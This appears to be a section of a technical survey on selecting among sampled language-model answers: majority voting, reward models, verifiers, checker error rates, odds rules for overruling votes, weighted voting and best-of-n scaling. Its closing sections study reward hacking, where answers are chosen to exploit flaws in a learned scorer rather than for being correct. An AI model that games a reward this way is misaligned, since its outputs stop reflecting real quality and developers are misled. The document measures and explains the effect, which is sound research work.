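None of the reward model, the judge or the model's own confidence beat the vote, even on questions chosen to expose a weakness of voting. The symbolic checker is an ordinary program that tests six parts of each written solution, including whether the proposed set is valid in the graph, and returns the earliest candidate with the highest total. When Vaidya and colleagues removed the validity test and kept the tests of structure and format, accuracy fell to 23.5%, below the accuracy of always taking the first candidate, so structure and format did not help identify correct answers here.

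The checker applied the same graph rule as the final grading, an advantage that a learned scorer cannot have. A program that applied only that rule would necessarily reach the coverage ceiling. The checker fell 9.7 points short because its total score also rewards other parts of the solution. In one pool, a correct answer scored 1 out of 6 and a wrong one scored 4. The checker's 42.1% indicates how much exact information about validity helps, but it is weak evidence of what better training could achieve.

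Neither showing the reward model the question nor using a larger judge made the learned scorers clearly better than the vote. The reward model had originally seen only the candidate's solution. Adding the question raised its accuracy by 5.5 points, but under the grading used for that comparison it only matched the vote, at 25.7% against 25.8%, while the checker reached 38.7%. Judges of two sizes were tested on a separate, harder set of 498 questions with a coverage of 23.1%. The judge with 12 billion parameters chose correctly 6.0% of the time. It gave its top score to 78% of all candidates, so it could hardly tell them apart. The judge with 72 billion parameters used a wider range of scores and wrote substantive criticisms of the causal reasoning, but it chose correctly only 8.6% of the time, against 8.2% for the vote, a difference well within the margin of error.

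Vaidya and colleagues also repeated the comparison with up to 32 candidates, using the model version they had trained to write solutions in the checker's format. Going from 16 to 32 candidates left the vote's accuracy at 32.5% but raised the checker's from 51.6% to 57.9%, so the extra candidates were still adding correct answers even though the vote no longer benefited from them.

### When most of the candidates are wrong

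Average accuracy can hide a selector's weakness, because almost any rule returns a correct answer when 30 of 32 candidates are correct. Selection is harder when only a few are. Korman reported the two situations separately for the inverse-reasoning verifier, which scores a candidate by how well its answer accounts for its written reasoning. The test used 32 candidates per question and included only questions with both correct and wrong candidates, so every question had a correct answer to find (100% coverage).

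| Questions | Random candidate | Majority vote | Inverse-reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, mostly correct (2,096) | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Countdown, mostly wrong (1,387) | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| GSM8K, mostly correct (331) | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |
| GSM8K, mostly wrong (141) | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |

When correct candidates were in the minority, the verifier picked one for 92.9% of the Countdown number puzzles but only 38.3% of the GSM8K word problems. A random pick would have been correct about equally often in both groups, so the difference comes from the verifier. Korman trained a separate verifier for each task, which rules out a failure to transfer from one task to the other. The difference is also too large to be plausibly due to chance, since the standard error on 141 questions is about four points.

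Even on GSM8K, the verifier's 38.3% on the harder questions was about twice the vote's score. But across all 472 mixed GSM8K questions, the verifier scored 76.5% and the vote 75.4%, because the verifier lost nearly as many correct answers on the easier questions as it gained on the harder ones.

### What a checker's errors cost

Real scorers differ in many ways at once, so comparing them leaves it unclear how much a given error rate reduces accuracy. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, controlled the error rate directly. OLMo-2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. A program marked each final answer correct or wrong using the answer key. Hou then reversed each verdict with a fixed probability and let the selector choose from the same answers again. In another condition, the program checked only whether the response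 contained the required format markers.

| Selection among 32 answers | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 0.772 | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 0.531 | 57% |
| Majority vote, no checker | 0.455 | 44% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 0.287 | 14% |
| Format check only | 0.213 | 1% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 0.211 | 0% |
| Single sample | 0.209 | 0% |

When a checker's verdicts are always correct, accuracy equals coverage. With a checker that is right 90% of the time, accuracy is 24 points lower than that, and with one that is right 70% of the time, it is much lower than with voting and no checker.

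#### Why a 10% error rate costs so much

Bayes' rule explains the loss. The selector sees only the verdicts, so what matters is how likely an accepted answer is to be correct. If a share p of the candidates is correct and the checker reverses a share e of its verdicts, then

P(correct | accepted) = p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e].

Suppose 210 of 1,000 candidates are correct, close to the average in Hou's experiment. If 10% of the checker's verdicts are reversed, it accepts 189 of the 210 correct candidates and 79 of the 790 wrong ones. About 70% of the 268 accepted candidates are then correct.

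On a harder question, only 20 of the 1,000 candidates might be correct. The same checker accepts 18 of those and 98 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 18 of the 116 accepted candidates, or about 16%, are correct. The checker is as accurate as before, but there are far more wrong candidates for it to accept by mistake.

| Share of candidates correct | Accepted and correct, 10% reversed | Accepted and correct, 30% reversed |
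|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 70% |
| 21% | 70% | 38% |
| 2% | 16% | 5% |

Once at least one candidate has passed, drawing more from the same model does not change these proportions, because further samples add correct and wrong acceptances in the same ratio. With only two possible verdicts, the selector cannot distinguish between the candidates that passed.

If 21% of the candidates were correct on every question, the 10% condition should have reached about 70% accuracy. It reached 53.1% because questions differ in difficulty. About 23% of the questions had no correct candidate. If the correct answers were spread evenly over the other questions, 27% of the candidates on each would be correct, and the formula would give 77% accuracy on those questions and 59% overall. The remaining six-point gap is consistent with differences in difficulty among the questions the model can solve. The formula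 flattens out as p rises, so accuracy increases less on questions with many correct candidates than it drops on questions with few.

#### Accepting wrong answers is the costlier mistake

Hou's checker makes both kinds of error at the same rate, but accepting a wrong candidate matters more than rejecting a correct one. As in Weaver's weighting, acceptance by a checker that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 9, which is the share of correct candidates it accepts (90%) divided by the share of wrong ones it accepts (10%). A stricter checker that accepts only half of the correct candidates but just 1% of the wrong ones has a factor of 50. On the hard question, where 2% of candidates are correct, an answer accepted by the stricter checker is correct about half the time, compared with 16% for the original.

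Rejecting correct candidates does little harm as long as the selector accepts another correct one, which is likely when there are many. Saad-Falcon and colleagues likewise argue that, in repeated sampling, a verifier can miss some correct answers if its approvals are reliable. The advantage is smaller on questions with only one correct candidate, because wrongly rejecting it leaves no correct answer to select.

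The format check failed for the opposite reason: it accepted nearly every response. On GSM8K's separate test set, with the same prompt, 94.2% of the model's responses had the required format and 18.3% were correct. Even if all the correct responses had that format, at most 19.4% of the accepted responses were correct. The check measures format, which has almost nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

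#### How far the result carries over

Hou's errors are random, but a learned scorer's usually are not. This matters because the same average error rate can reduce accuracy by different amounts, depending on where the errors fall. A checker that reversed every verdict on a random 10% of questions and made no mistakes on the others would have the same 10% error rate. However, it could lose at most about 8 points of accuracy, compared with the 24 points that Hou measured. Scattered errors reduce accuracy more because they can let a wrong candidate through on any question.

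A scorer that accepts a common mistake could do more harm than one that errs at random, because it accepts every candidate that repeats the mistake. To predict selection accuracy, a developer therefore needs to know how often the scorer accepts wrong candidates on questions where correct ones are rare, not only its overall error rate.

Hou also used the degraded checkers to train the model, rewarding each answer that the checker accepted. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement from perfect verdicts, whereas selection kept 57%. Random errors partly cancel in training because it averages rewards over many answers, but selection depends on a single accepted answer. A scorer's success as a training reward is therefore weak evidence that it will select well.

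### Do benchmarks for scorers predict selection?

Developers often choose a reward model from a leaderboard such as the widely used RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two answers higher. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' comparison, RewardBench rankings were a poor guide to which model would select answers best. The top-ranked model reached 78.2% on MATH500, almost the same as a single sample, while the best available reward model reached 94.4%. On GPQA Diamond, the top-ranked model reached 49.7% and the best reached 58.4%. Among models of at most 8 billion parameters, the top-ranked one averaged 55.7% over the four benchmarks, below the 57.2% from voting.

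Picking the best model after seeing the results makes it look somewhat better than it is, but a 16-point difference on 500 questions is too large to be due to chance. A more likely reason is that the pool included several reward models trained for mathematics, which a general leaderboard may rank below models with broader skills.

Tests on pairs are also easier than selecting from a larger set. Suppose a scorer ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 90% of the time. To select the only correct candidate among eight, it has to rank that candidate above all seven others. If the seven comparisons were independent, it would succeed with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%. They are not independent, since all seven use the same score for the correct answer, so the actual probability is higher, but it can still be well below 90%.

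A small average error does not guarantee good selection either. Vaidya and colleagues trained a small model to predict their symbolic checker's total, which runs from 0 to 6, and its typical error was 0.83. They tested it on 4,500 pools of questions about the size of a causal effect. The small model selected a correct answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the vote and 79.9% for the checker itself. Coverage was 84.3%. Errors of less than one point can reverse the order of the top few scores.

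#### A test of the link

*When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026) examines whether a verifier's test score predicts how well it works as a selector. The verifiers judge whether a statement agrees with a video. Weng and Huang built two tests from the same 400 videos, each pairing a true statement with a false one. In the first, the false statement denies that an event occurs. In the second, it keeps the event but changes a detail, for example by claiming that some jars are fully visible when they are partly hidden.

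Among four verifiers that gave a verdict without written reasoning, InternVL was best at rejecting denials and Qwen was best at rejecting changed details. However, InternVL scored 86.5% on the denial test with the video and 74.6% without it, so it could reject most denials without the video.

Weng and Huang then had another model write five answers to each question and let each verifier pick one. The first answer was correct 44.0% of the time, and at least one of the five was correct for about 72% of questions. InternVL, the verifier one would select using the denial test, raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points, while Qwen, the one favored by the changed-detail test, raised it by 9 to 10. Relying on the denial test therefore lost about half of the gain Qwen provided, and even Qwen achieved only about a third of the gain possible with perfect selection.

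The second test worked better because its false statements resembled the answering model's mistakes. Of 100 wrong answers that Weng and Huang labelled by hand, 73 got a detail wrong, 3 denied the event and 24 contained other errors. The evidence comes from one answering model and one set of videos, but any scorer can pass a test by rejecting errors that the answering model seldom makes.

The most relevant test for a developer is to sample several answers per question from the model in use, label them, and count how often each scorer picks a correct one. With 100 questions, the standard error of a scorer's accuracy can be as high as five percentage points, so a test of that size can identify the worst scorers but not rank the good ones.

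## When a selector should overrule the majority vote

Suppose three of four candidate answers are 12, the fourth is 15, and a scorer gives the 15 the highest score. The selector then has to weigh that score against the vote. The vote is evidence too, because an answer that a model reaches three times out of four is usually more likely to be right than one it reaches once.

### The odds rule

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, turn this comparison into a rule. If an answer with a given number of votes is correct with probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p). The strength of a verdict is its likelihood ratio:

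Λ = P(verdict | answer correct) / P(verdict | answer wrong).

By Bayes' rule, a verdict in favour of the minority answer multiplies that answer's odds by Λ. The selector should therefore prefer the minority answer only if

Λ > (odds of the majority answer) / (odds of the minority answer).

If the 12 has an 80% chance of being right and the 15 has a 20% chance, their odds are 4 and 0.25, so a checker's ratio has to exceed 4 / 0.25 = 16. Of the two checkers compared earlier, only the stricter one meets this threshold, with a ratio of 50. The one that is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 9.

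The rule is stricter than it needs to be when only one answer can be right. Approval of the 15 is then also evidence against the 12, but the rule leaves the odds of the 12 at 4. Updating both answers gives

P(15 correct | verdict) / P(12 correct | verdict) = Λ × 0.2 / 0.8,

so any ratio above 4 justifies the switch. With a ratio of 9, the 15 rises to 69% and the 12 falls to 31%. The odds rule compares the new 69% with the old 80% and keeps the 12. It is exact only when approval of one answer has no bearing on the other, as with two drafts of an email that could both be good.

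The probabilities have to come from labelled data. Agrawal and colleagues found that, on a development set from GSM8K, answers with one of four votes were correct 9.7% of the time, those with two votes 51.1%, and those with three 77.8%. These rates give the following minimum ratios.

| Vote | Odds rule | If only one answer can be right |
|---|---|---|
| 3–1 | 32.4 | 8.0 |
| 2–1–1 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| 2–2 | 1 | 1 |

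### Self-checking against an independent checker

The same researchers tested selection on 2,918 instances, each consisting of a mathematics problem and four answers to it from one small model (4 to 12 billion parameters). The problems came from GSM8K, MATH500 and the harder exam questions in JEEBench. About half were original problems, and the rest had one condition changed, often so that the obvious method for the original gives a wrong answer.

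If all four candidates agreed, the system returned their answer without a check. Otherwise, a checker read one solution for each distinct answer, without seeing the vote counts. It had to quote the facts each solution relied on, mark whether the solution used them correctly, and call the solution sound or flawed. The system chose among the answers that passed without a fault, and kept the majority answer if none did.

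In one condition, the answering model checked its own candidates. In another, gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model with 117 billion parameters, checked them. In a third, gpt-oss-120b reasoned freely about the same candidates before choosing, without the structured form. The majority vote scored 88.5%, 56.4% and 24.0% on the three benchmarks, and the table shows the change from those scores in percentage points.

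| | GSM8K | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model checks itself | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| Independent checker, structured | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| Independent checker, free-form | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |
| Perfect selection | +6.1 | +12.4 | +17.9 |
| *Original problems only:* structured | +3.8 | +6.7 | +2.8 |
| *Original problems only:* free-form | +4.5 | +9.8 | +13.2 |

Self-checking corrected 79 wrong majority answers but replaced 157 right ones. The independent checker, using the same structured form, corrected 148 wrong answers and replaced 4 right ones. The self-checking loss on JEEBench alone could be due to chance.

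The likelihood ratios explain the difference. On GSM8K, the answering models approved 57% of their correct candidates and 36.5% of their wrong ones, a ratio of 1.6. Also counting a "flawed" verdict on the majority answer raises the ratio to at most 2.3, which is only enough to break a tie. The independent checker approved 86.7% of correct candidates and 1.8% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 48. Its ratio was 11.8 on MATH500 and 48.9 on JEEBench.

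Most of the successful corrections involved weak majorities, such as 2–1–1 splits. For 3–1 splits on MATH500, the odds rule required a ratio of 27.9, and the checker's was only 11.8. The system still overruled such majorities five times and corrected an error each time. On GSM8K, where the checker fell slightly short of the required ratio, the system overruled 3–1 majorities 14 times, correcting ten errors and introducing two. These results fit the argument that the odds rule is too strict for problems with one right answer, but they cover only 19 cases.

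The structured form did worse than free-form judging because it made the checker approve few answers, even correct ones. On JEEBench, the checker approved only 25% of correct candidates, and the system kept the majority answer on 109 of the 138 questions that it could have corrected. The likelihood ratio was still high because it measures how reliable an approval is, not how often the checker approves. Agrawal and colleagues could not establish why the form had this effect. The structured form also used more tokens, adding 44% to 100% to the tokens used for sampling, compared with 21% to 69% for free-form judging.

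The altered problems favour gpt-oss-120b because a problem entered the set only if this model had solved it and reached the intended answer. The original problems were not filtered this way, and the gains on them are similar, so the filtering does not explain the result. JEEBench is weaker evidence because the researchers had used it to develop an earlier version of the method.

The disagreement gate avoids the most checking when questions are easy. On GSM8K, it skipped the check for 74% of questions, and 98% of those unanimous answers were right. On JEEBench, it skipped the check for only 10%, and 46% of those unanimous answers were wrong. No selector can correct these errors, because the candidates include no other answer.

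### Independence and close votes

The independent checker differed from the answering models in size, model family and reasoning training, so this experiment cannot show which difference mattered. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) found that family matters. In that study, 37 models judged their own and one another's answers on nine benchmarks, and the gain from checking was the accuracy of approved answers minus the accuracy of all answers. Models gained least from checking themselves, more from checkers in the same family, and most from checkers in other families. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve wrong answers from their own family. One possible reason for the small gain from self-checking is that recent reasoning models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from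 Qwen3 models, but in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

A checker's average accuracy can also mislead, because its verdict matters most on close votes. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, sampled seven answers per mathematics problem from GPT-4o mini, marked each one right or wrong, and replaced one of the seven votes with a verdict from another call. That can change the majority only if the vote was 4–3, which happened in 59 of 570 cases. In those cases, verdicts from the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy by 24.2 points. A further sample from GPT-4o mini did not raise accuracy, because it was right only 44% of the time on the close votes, compared with 65% overall.

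When the two models swapped roles, the weaker model's verdicts lowered accuracy on close votes by 11.2 points. This setup needs an answer key, so it can serve as a diagnostic but not as a selector. Under ordinary voting over the answers themselves, the loss shrank to 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. A weak model's wrong answer usually matches no other candidate's, so its single vote rarely changes the winner. The strong model still gained 15 points on the questions where one vote could change the winner.

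In a programming test by Shu, a verifier that was right 87% of the time overall was right on only 5 of 14 close votes. The sample is tiny, but it shows why developers should estimate the likelihood ratio on questions where the candidates disagree. A ratio measured on all questions includes many easy ones where the verdict cannot change the selected answer.

Using different models as voters does not remove the problem. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. Of these debates, 686 ended in a 2–1 split, and the minority was right in 25.5% of them. A language model that read the debates and could overrule the vote did more harm than good. A small statistical classifier did better because its threshold allowed it to overturn at most 5% of correct majority decisions, and 81.2% of its reversals were correct. Its inputs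 included how the debaters changed their positions and how GPT-4o rated their arguments, so a language model's opinion was one signal among several.

### Selecting well or solving anew

A strong checker can outperform the majority vote without being good at comparing candidates, because it can work out the answer itself and pick the candidate that matches. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about long videos, uses two controls to separate the ability to compare candidates from the ability to solve the question.

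The first control gives the checker the same question without the candidates. The *selection increment* is the checker's accuracy with the candidates minus its accuracy without them. The second control counts a choice as correct only if it is also among the candidates. Otherwise, a checker that ignores the candidates and names a different, correct option gets credit for selecting.

In the main test, Qwen3.5-27B answered each of 1,837 questions eight times. The majority vote was right on 58.9% of them, and coverage was 78.8%. Five checkers then watched the videos and chose from the same answers.

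| Checker | Alone | Selecting | Selection increment | Compared with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27.7% | 56.4% | +28.7 | −2.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | +17.6 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | +10.9 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |

Checkers that are more accurate on their own gain less from seeing the candidate answers. A poor solver can gain a lot from eight answers by a better one, so a large gain does not indicate a good selector. Phi-3.5-Vision gained 19.3 points from the candidates but still did worse than the majority vote. The figures for Qwen3.5-27B are too low because a length limit cut off its responses, which affected solving much more than selecting. With a higher limit, its selections only matched the majority vote.

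GPT-5.6 Sol did better when given the candidate answers than either the majority vote or its own unaided answers. Its lead over the vote was 3.1 points, but this fell to 1.8 points when only choices from the candidate set counted, and the smaller lead was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

On TempCompass, another video benchmark, the vote scored 79.2%. The checker Muse Spark 1.1 reached 87.2% by selecting among the candidates, but it scored 88.3% when it answered without them. On VRBench, where the vote was already right 91% of the time, both Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol lowered accuracy. This fits the odds rule, since a majority answer with a 91% chance of being right has odds of about 10 to 1. The rule does not explain the result on MLVU-Test, where the vote scored only 73% and neither checker clearly improved on it.

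### When the checker could have answered alone

If the checker is stronger than the answering model, selection should be compared with asking the checker the question directly. Let S be the cost of sampling all the candidates, g the share of questions on which they disagree, V the cost of a check, and D the cost of a direct answer from the checker. If the checker runs only when the candidates disagree, selection costs S + gV per question on average, and the direct answer costs D.

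For example, with S = 4 and V = D = 20, selection totals 4 + 0.26 × 20 = 9.2 if the candidates disagree on 26% of questions, as on GSM8K. That is less than half the total for running the checker on every question. If they disagree on 90%, as on JEEBench, the total is 22, which is more than the 20 for a direct answer. Selection therefore saves the most when the candidates rarely disagree. A check can also use more tokens than an answer, because the checker has to read several solutions. In the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, one structured check on GSM8K used about 4,000 tokens, more than all four samples together.

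A stronger model answering directly can also score higher than the weaker model's coverage, which is the upper limit for selection. Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how gpt-oss-120b does alone on the original problems. On the altered ones it would score close to 100%, because the filter kept only problems that it had solved. They found that three larger models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, averaged 96.9% on GSM8K by majority vote. Coverage for the small models was 94.5%, so even perfect selection among their candidates would have scored lower.

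Before deploying a strong checker, a developer should therefore compare the accuracy of the vote, the checker's selections, and the checker's own answers on the same labelled questions. *Selecting or Solving?* recommends skipping the check where the vote is already near its ceiling, and otherwise trying a clearly stronger checker from a different model family. If the checker's selections do not beat the vote, the developer should use either the vote or the checker's own answers, whichever is more accurate. The TempCompass result is a reason to test the checker's own answers even when its selections do beat the vote.

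### Weighted voting

A weighted vote adds up the scores of the candidates behind each answer, so it takes into account both their scores, which a majority vote ignores, and how many of them agree, which best-of-n ignores. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that, for voters who err independently, the best weight for each voter is the logarithm of its odds of being right. If all voters are equally accurate, the weights are equal and the plain vote is optimal. Scores therefore help only if they distinguish more reliable candidates from less reliable ones.

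Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the weight for a candidate with score s:

w = log [P(s | correct) / P(s | wrong)] + log [q(m − 1) / (1 − q)].

The first term is the logarithm of the score's likelihood ratio. In the second term, q is the chance that a candidate from this model is correct and m is the number of distinct answers, so each vote counts more when the model is reliable.

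In the earlier example, eight candidates gave 12 four times, 15 three times and 9 once. If q is 0.4, the second term is log(0.8 / 0.6) = 0.29. If each 12 has a score with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, its weight is −0.69 + 0.29 = −0.40, and the four 12s total about −1.6. If each 15 has a ratio of 2, the three 15s total about 2.9. Each additional 12 with such a low score reduces the total for 12, whereas it would increase that total in a vote that adds up positive scores.

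Like Weaver's estimates, the formula assumes that candidates make errors independently, so it gives too much weight to a mistake that several candidates share. The odds rule avoids this problem for the vote itself, because it uses the measured accuracy of answers that received the same number of votes.

In practice, Kuang and colleagues used a simpler weight, log[s / (1 − s)] − log[b / (1 − b)], and chose b using labelled questions. A score s counts for an answer if it is above b and against it if it is below. They tested this weight on MATH with several process reward models and 32 candidates per question. The table shows accuracy averaged over five answering models.

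| Scorer | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Raw scores as weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 52.7% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 58.3% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 58.9% | 57.1% | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 61.8% | 57.1% | 60.8% | 63.3% |

With the weakest scorer, best-of-n fell 4.4 points below the majority vote, while both weighted votes stayed slightly above it. With the better scorers, fitted weights beat both best-of-n and the plain vote. Their advantage over best-of-n is small when the scorer is very good. With Skywork-PRM-1.5B, fitted weights reached 65.9% and best-of-n 65.3%. Fitted weights also need fewer samples than raw-score weights. Across all pairs of models and scorers, they matched the accuracy of raw-score weighting with 37% of the computation on MATH and 21% on MATH500.

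Weighting the votes helps even with very few candidates, since a plain vote between two different answers is a tie. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), a light verifier raised accuracy with two candidates on MATH500 from 70.0% under a plain vote to 72.7%. A single answer, generated by choosing the model's most likely token at each step, scored 71.0%.

A selector can also learn how much the vote should count. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small ranker on five features, including an answer's share of the votes relative to the leading answer's, its length, and its similarity in meaning to the other answers. With 99 samples, the ranker improved on the vote's accuracy by 6.8% and 8.0%, in relative terms, on two sets of factual questions, and by 3.6% on MATH500. But it transferred poorly to mathematics, averaging 59.8% accuracy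 on MATH500 when trained on mathematics and only 50% to 52% when trained on either set of factual questions. Kuang and colleagues' single fitted parameter transferred better. Weights fitted on one academic subject and applied to the others averaged 58.2%, compared with 57.6% for raw scores and 54.4% for the plain vote.

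## Why drawing more candidates can lower accuracy

Drawing more candidates can lower accuracy, even though it can only raise coverage. Best-of-n returns the highest-scored answer, and the highest score tends to rise as the pool grows. This helps only as long as higher-scored answers are more likely to be correct, and among the very highest scores they can be less likely to be correct.

### When the scorer is merely noisy

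The simplest model assumes that scores and true quality both follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of ρ between them. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove that the expected gain from best-of-n is then

gain with the scorer = ρ × gain with a perfect scorer.

The proof splits an answer's quality into ρ times its score plus a random part unrelated to the score. The random part still averages zero when answers are chosen by score, so only the first part contributes to the average gain. The highest of eight draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.42, so choosing among eight candidates raises quality by an average of 1.42 standard deviations with a perfect scorer (ρ = 1) and 0.71 with a scorer with ρ = 0.5. With 64 candidates, the gains are 2.34 and 1.17.

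In this model, more candidates always help if ρ is positive, but a weak scorer needs many more of them to achieve the same gain. A perfect scorer gains 1.03 with four candidates, while a scorer with ρ = 0.5 needs about 31. For very large pools, the number needed to match a perfect scorer with n candidates approaches n^(1/ρ²). This formula greatly overestimates the number for small pools, giving 4⁴ = 256 in this example instead of 31.

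Correlation with true quality was a poor guide to how well real scorers picked answers. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's tests, on short programs that a computer could run and grade, a learned scorer had a correlation of about 0.5, but with 4,096 candidates its picks reached only 32% of the quality of a perfect scorer's picks. Language-model judges of code had a correlation of only 0.12, yet their picks reached 74% with 32 candidates. The 74% includes the quality a random pick would have had. A version of the model based on ranks instead of raw scores predicted the judges' results with a median error of 4%.

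Under the model, accuracy also cannot fall as more candidates are drawn, but sometimes it does. In a simpler set of programs, built from six operations, the learned scorer's picks improved up to about 512 candidates and then got worse. At 2,048 candidates, their average quality was 0.10, close to the 0.08 of a single sample, while selecting by running the programs gave 0.83.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain why ordinary noise is not enough. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, expected quality rises with the score in a straight line of slope

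Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)].

When answer quality and the predictor's error have equal variances, an answer that scores one point higher is half a point better on average, however high the score already is. Drawing more candidates therefore lowers the average quality of the selected answer only if the predictor's errors are more common or larger among the top scores.

### The best correct answer against the best wrong one

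For questions with right and wrong answers, best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scored correct candidate outscores the highest-scored wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) works out what this implies as n grows.

Suppose the scores of correct answers to a question follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is roughly

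μ + σ√(2 ln m).

With few candidates, the square root is small, and the top score usually comes from the group with the higher mean. As n grows, the second term dominates, and the top score comes from the group with the wider spread. This gives four patterns.

| | Wrong answers have the narrower spread | Wrong answers have the wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers have the higher mean | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises, then falls |
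| Correct answers have the lower mean | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls |

A rise followed by a fall therefore requires μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c. The two top scores draw level when

μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n),

and solving for n gives

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.5, n* is e², or about 7. If the spreads differ by 0.3, n* is about 260, and if they differ by 0.2, it is about 270,000. A small change in the spread of wrong answers can therefore determine whether accuracy starts to fall within the number of candidates usually drawn or too late to matter.

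The formula gives an approximate crossover, not the number of candidates that maximizes accuracy. It ignores the share of candidates that are correct, and √(2 ln n) overstates the highest of a few draws. Suppose half of all candidates for a question are correct, with correct scores averaging 1 (standard deviation 1) and wrong scores averaging 0 (standard deviation 1.5). Calculated directly, accuracy is 50% with one candidate, peaks at about 65% with five, returns to 50% at around 60, and falls to about 35% at 256. The formula gives 7, which is close to the peak in this case but well below the 60 or so candidates at which a correct and a wrong answer are equally likely to score highest.

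In the same example, an answer that scores 1.8 is correct 69% of the time, but the chance falls to 50% at a score of 3.5 and 12% at a score of 5. Drawing more candidates pushes the top score past the range where a high score is good evidence that the answer is correct.

The checkers in Hou's experiment could not cause this kind of drop in accuracy because they only accept or reject answers, so a wrong answer cannot score higher than a correct one that also passed.

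### How often accuracy falls in practice

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of a problem and an answering model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models that rank highly on a public benchmark scored 10,000 answers for each pair. To estimate accuracy for a given n, the researchers drew n of the answers at random 1,000 times.

The two conditions for a fall in accuracy were common. The researchers report average scores from six reward models on three combinations of benchmark and answering model, for a total of 18 cases. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18, and wrong answers had the wider spread of scores in 16. On individual problems, both conditions held about 71% of the time.

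Even so, average accuracy kept rising. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, it rose from 33.5% with 32 candidates to 39.5% with 8,192. It fell only on the pairs where reward hacking occurred, from 15.7% to 4.9%. Those pairs are defined by a drop in accuracy, so a decline is expected, but its size shows that extra samples can remove most of the correct picks on some problems while the overall average improves.

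One reason accuracy doesn't fall on most problems is that the crossover, n*, can require a very large number of samples. On GSM8K, average scores give an n* of about 120 for the same Skywork model and about 20 for RAMO, the reward model with particularly frequent falls in accuracy. On MATH, with answers from the older model Pythia-12B, the spreads for the Skywork model are so similar that n* exceeds any number of samples a system could draw. These estimates are rough because averages hide differences between problems.

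A wide spread in wrong answers' scores can also be harmless, because standard deviation includes unusually low scores and only high-scoring wrong answers can be selected. On GSM8K, wrong answers' scores had a longer tail on the low side for all six reward models. The normal distribution was also often a poor fit. For the Skywork model on the Pythia answers, only 9% of the wrong-answer distributions passed a standard test for normality. This affects n*, which assumes normally distributed scores, but not the comparison of top scores, which holds for any distribution.

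### Measuring overoptimization

When selecting too strongly on an imperfect score lowers true quality, the effect is called overoptimization, or reward hacking. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of it in 2022. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because human ratings of so many answers would have been too expensive. The large model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected answers with the small models and scored the selected answers with the large one.

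They measured the strength of selection by how far it shifts the returned answers from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n, this distance (the KL divergence) is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.2 for 8 candidates and 10 for 60,000. With d = √KL, the gain in true quality closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The constants α and β are fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.25 give a peak gain of 1 at about 150 candidates, and the gain is still 0.66 at 60,000. The decline is slow because d grows very slowly with n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

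Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger answering model gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

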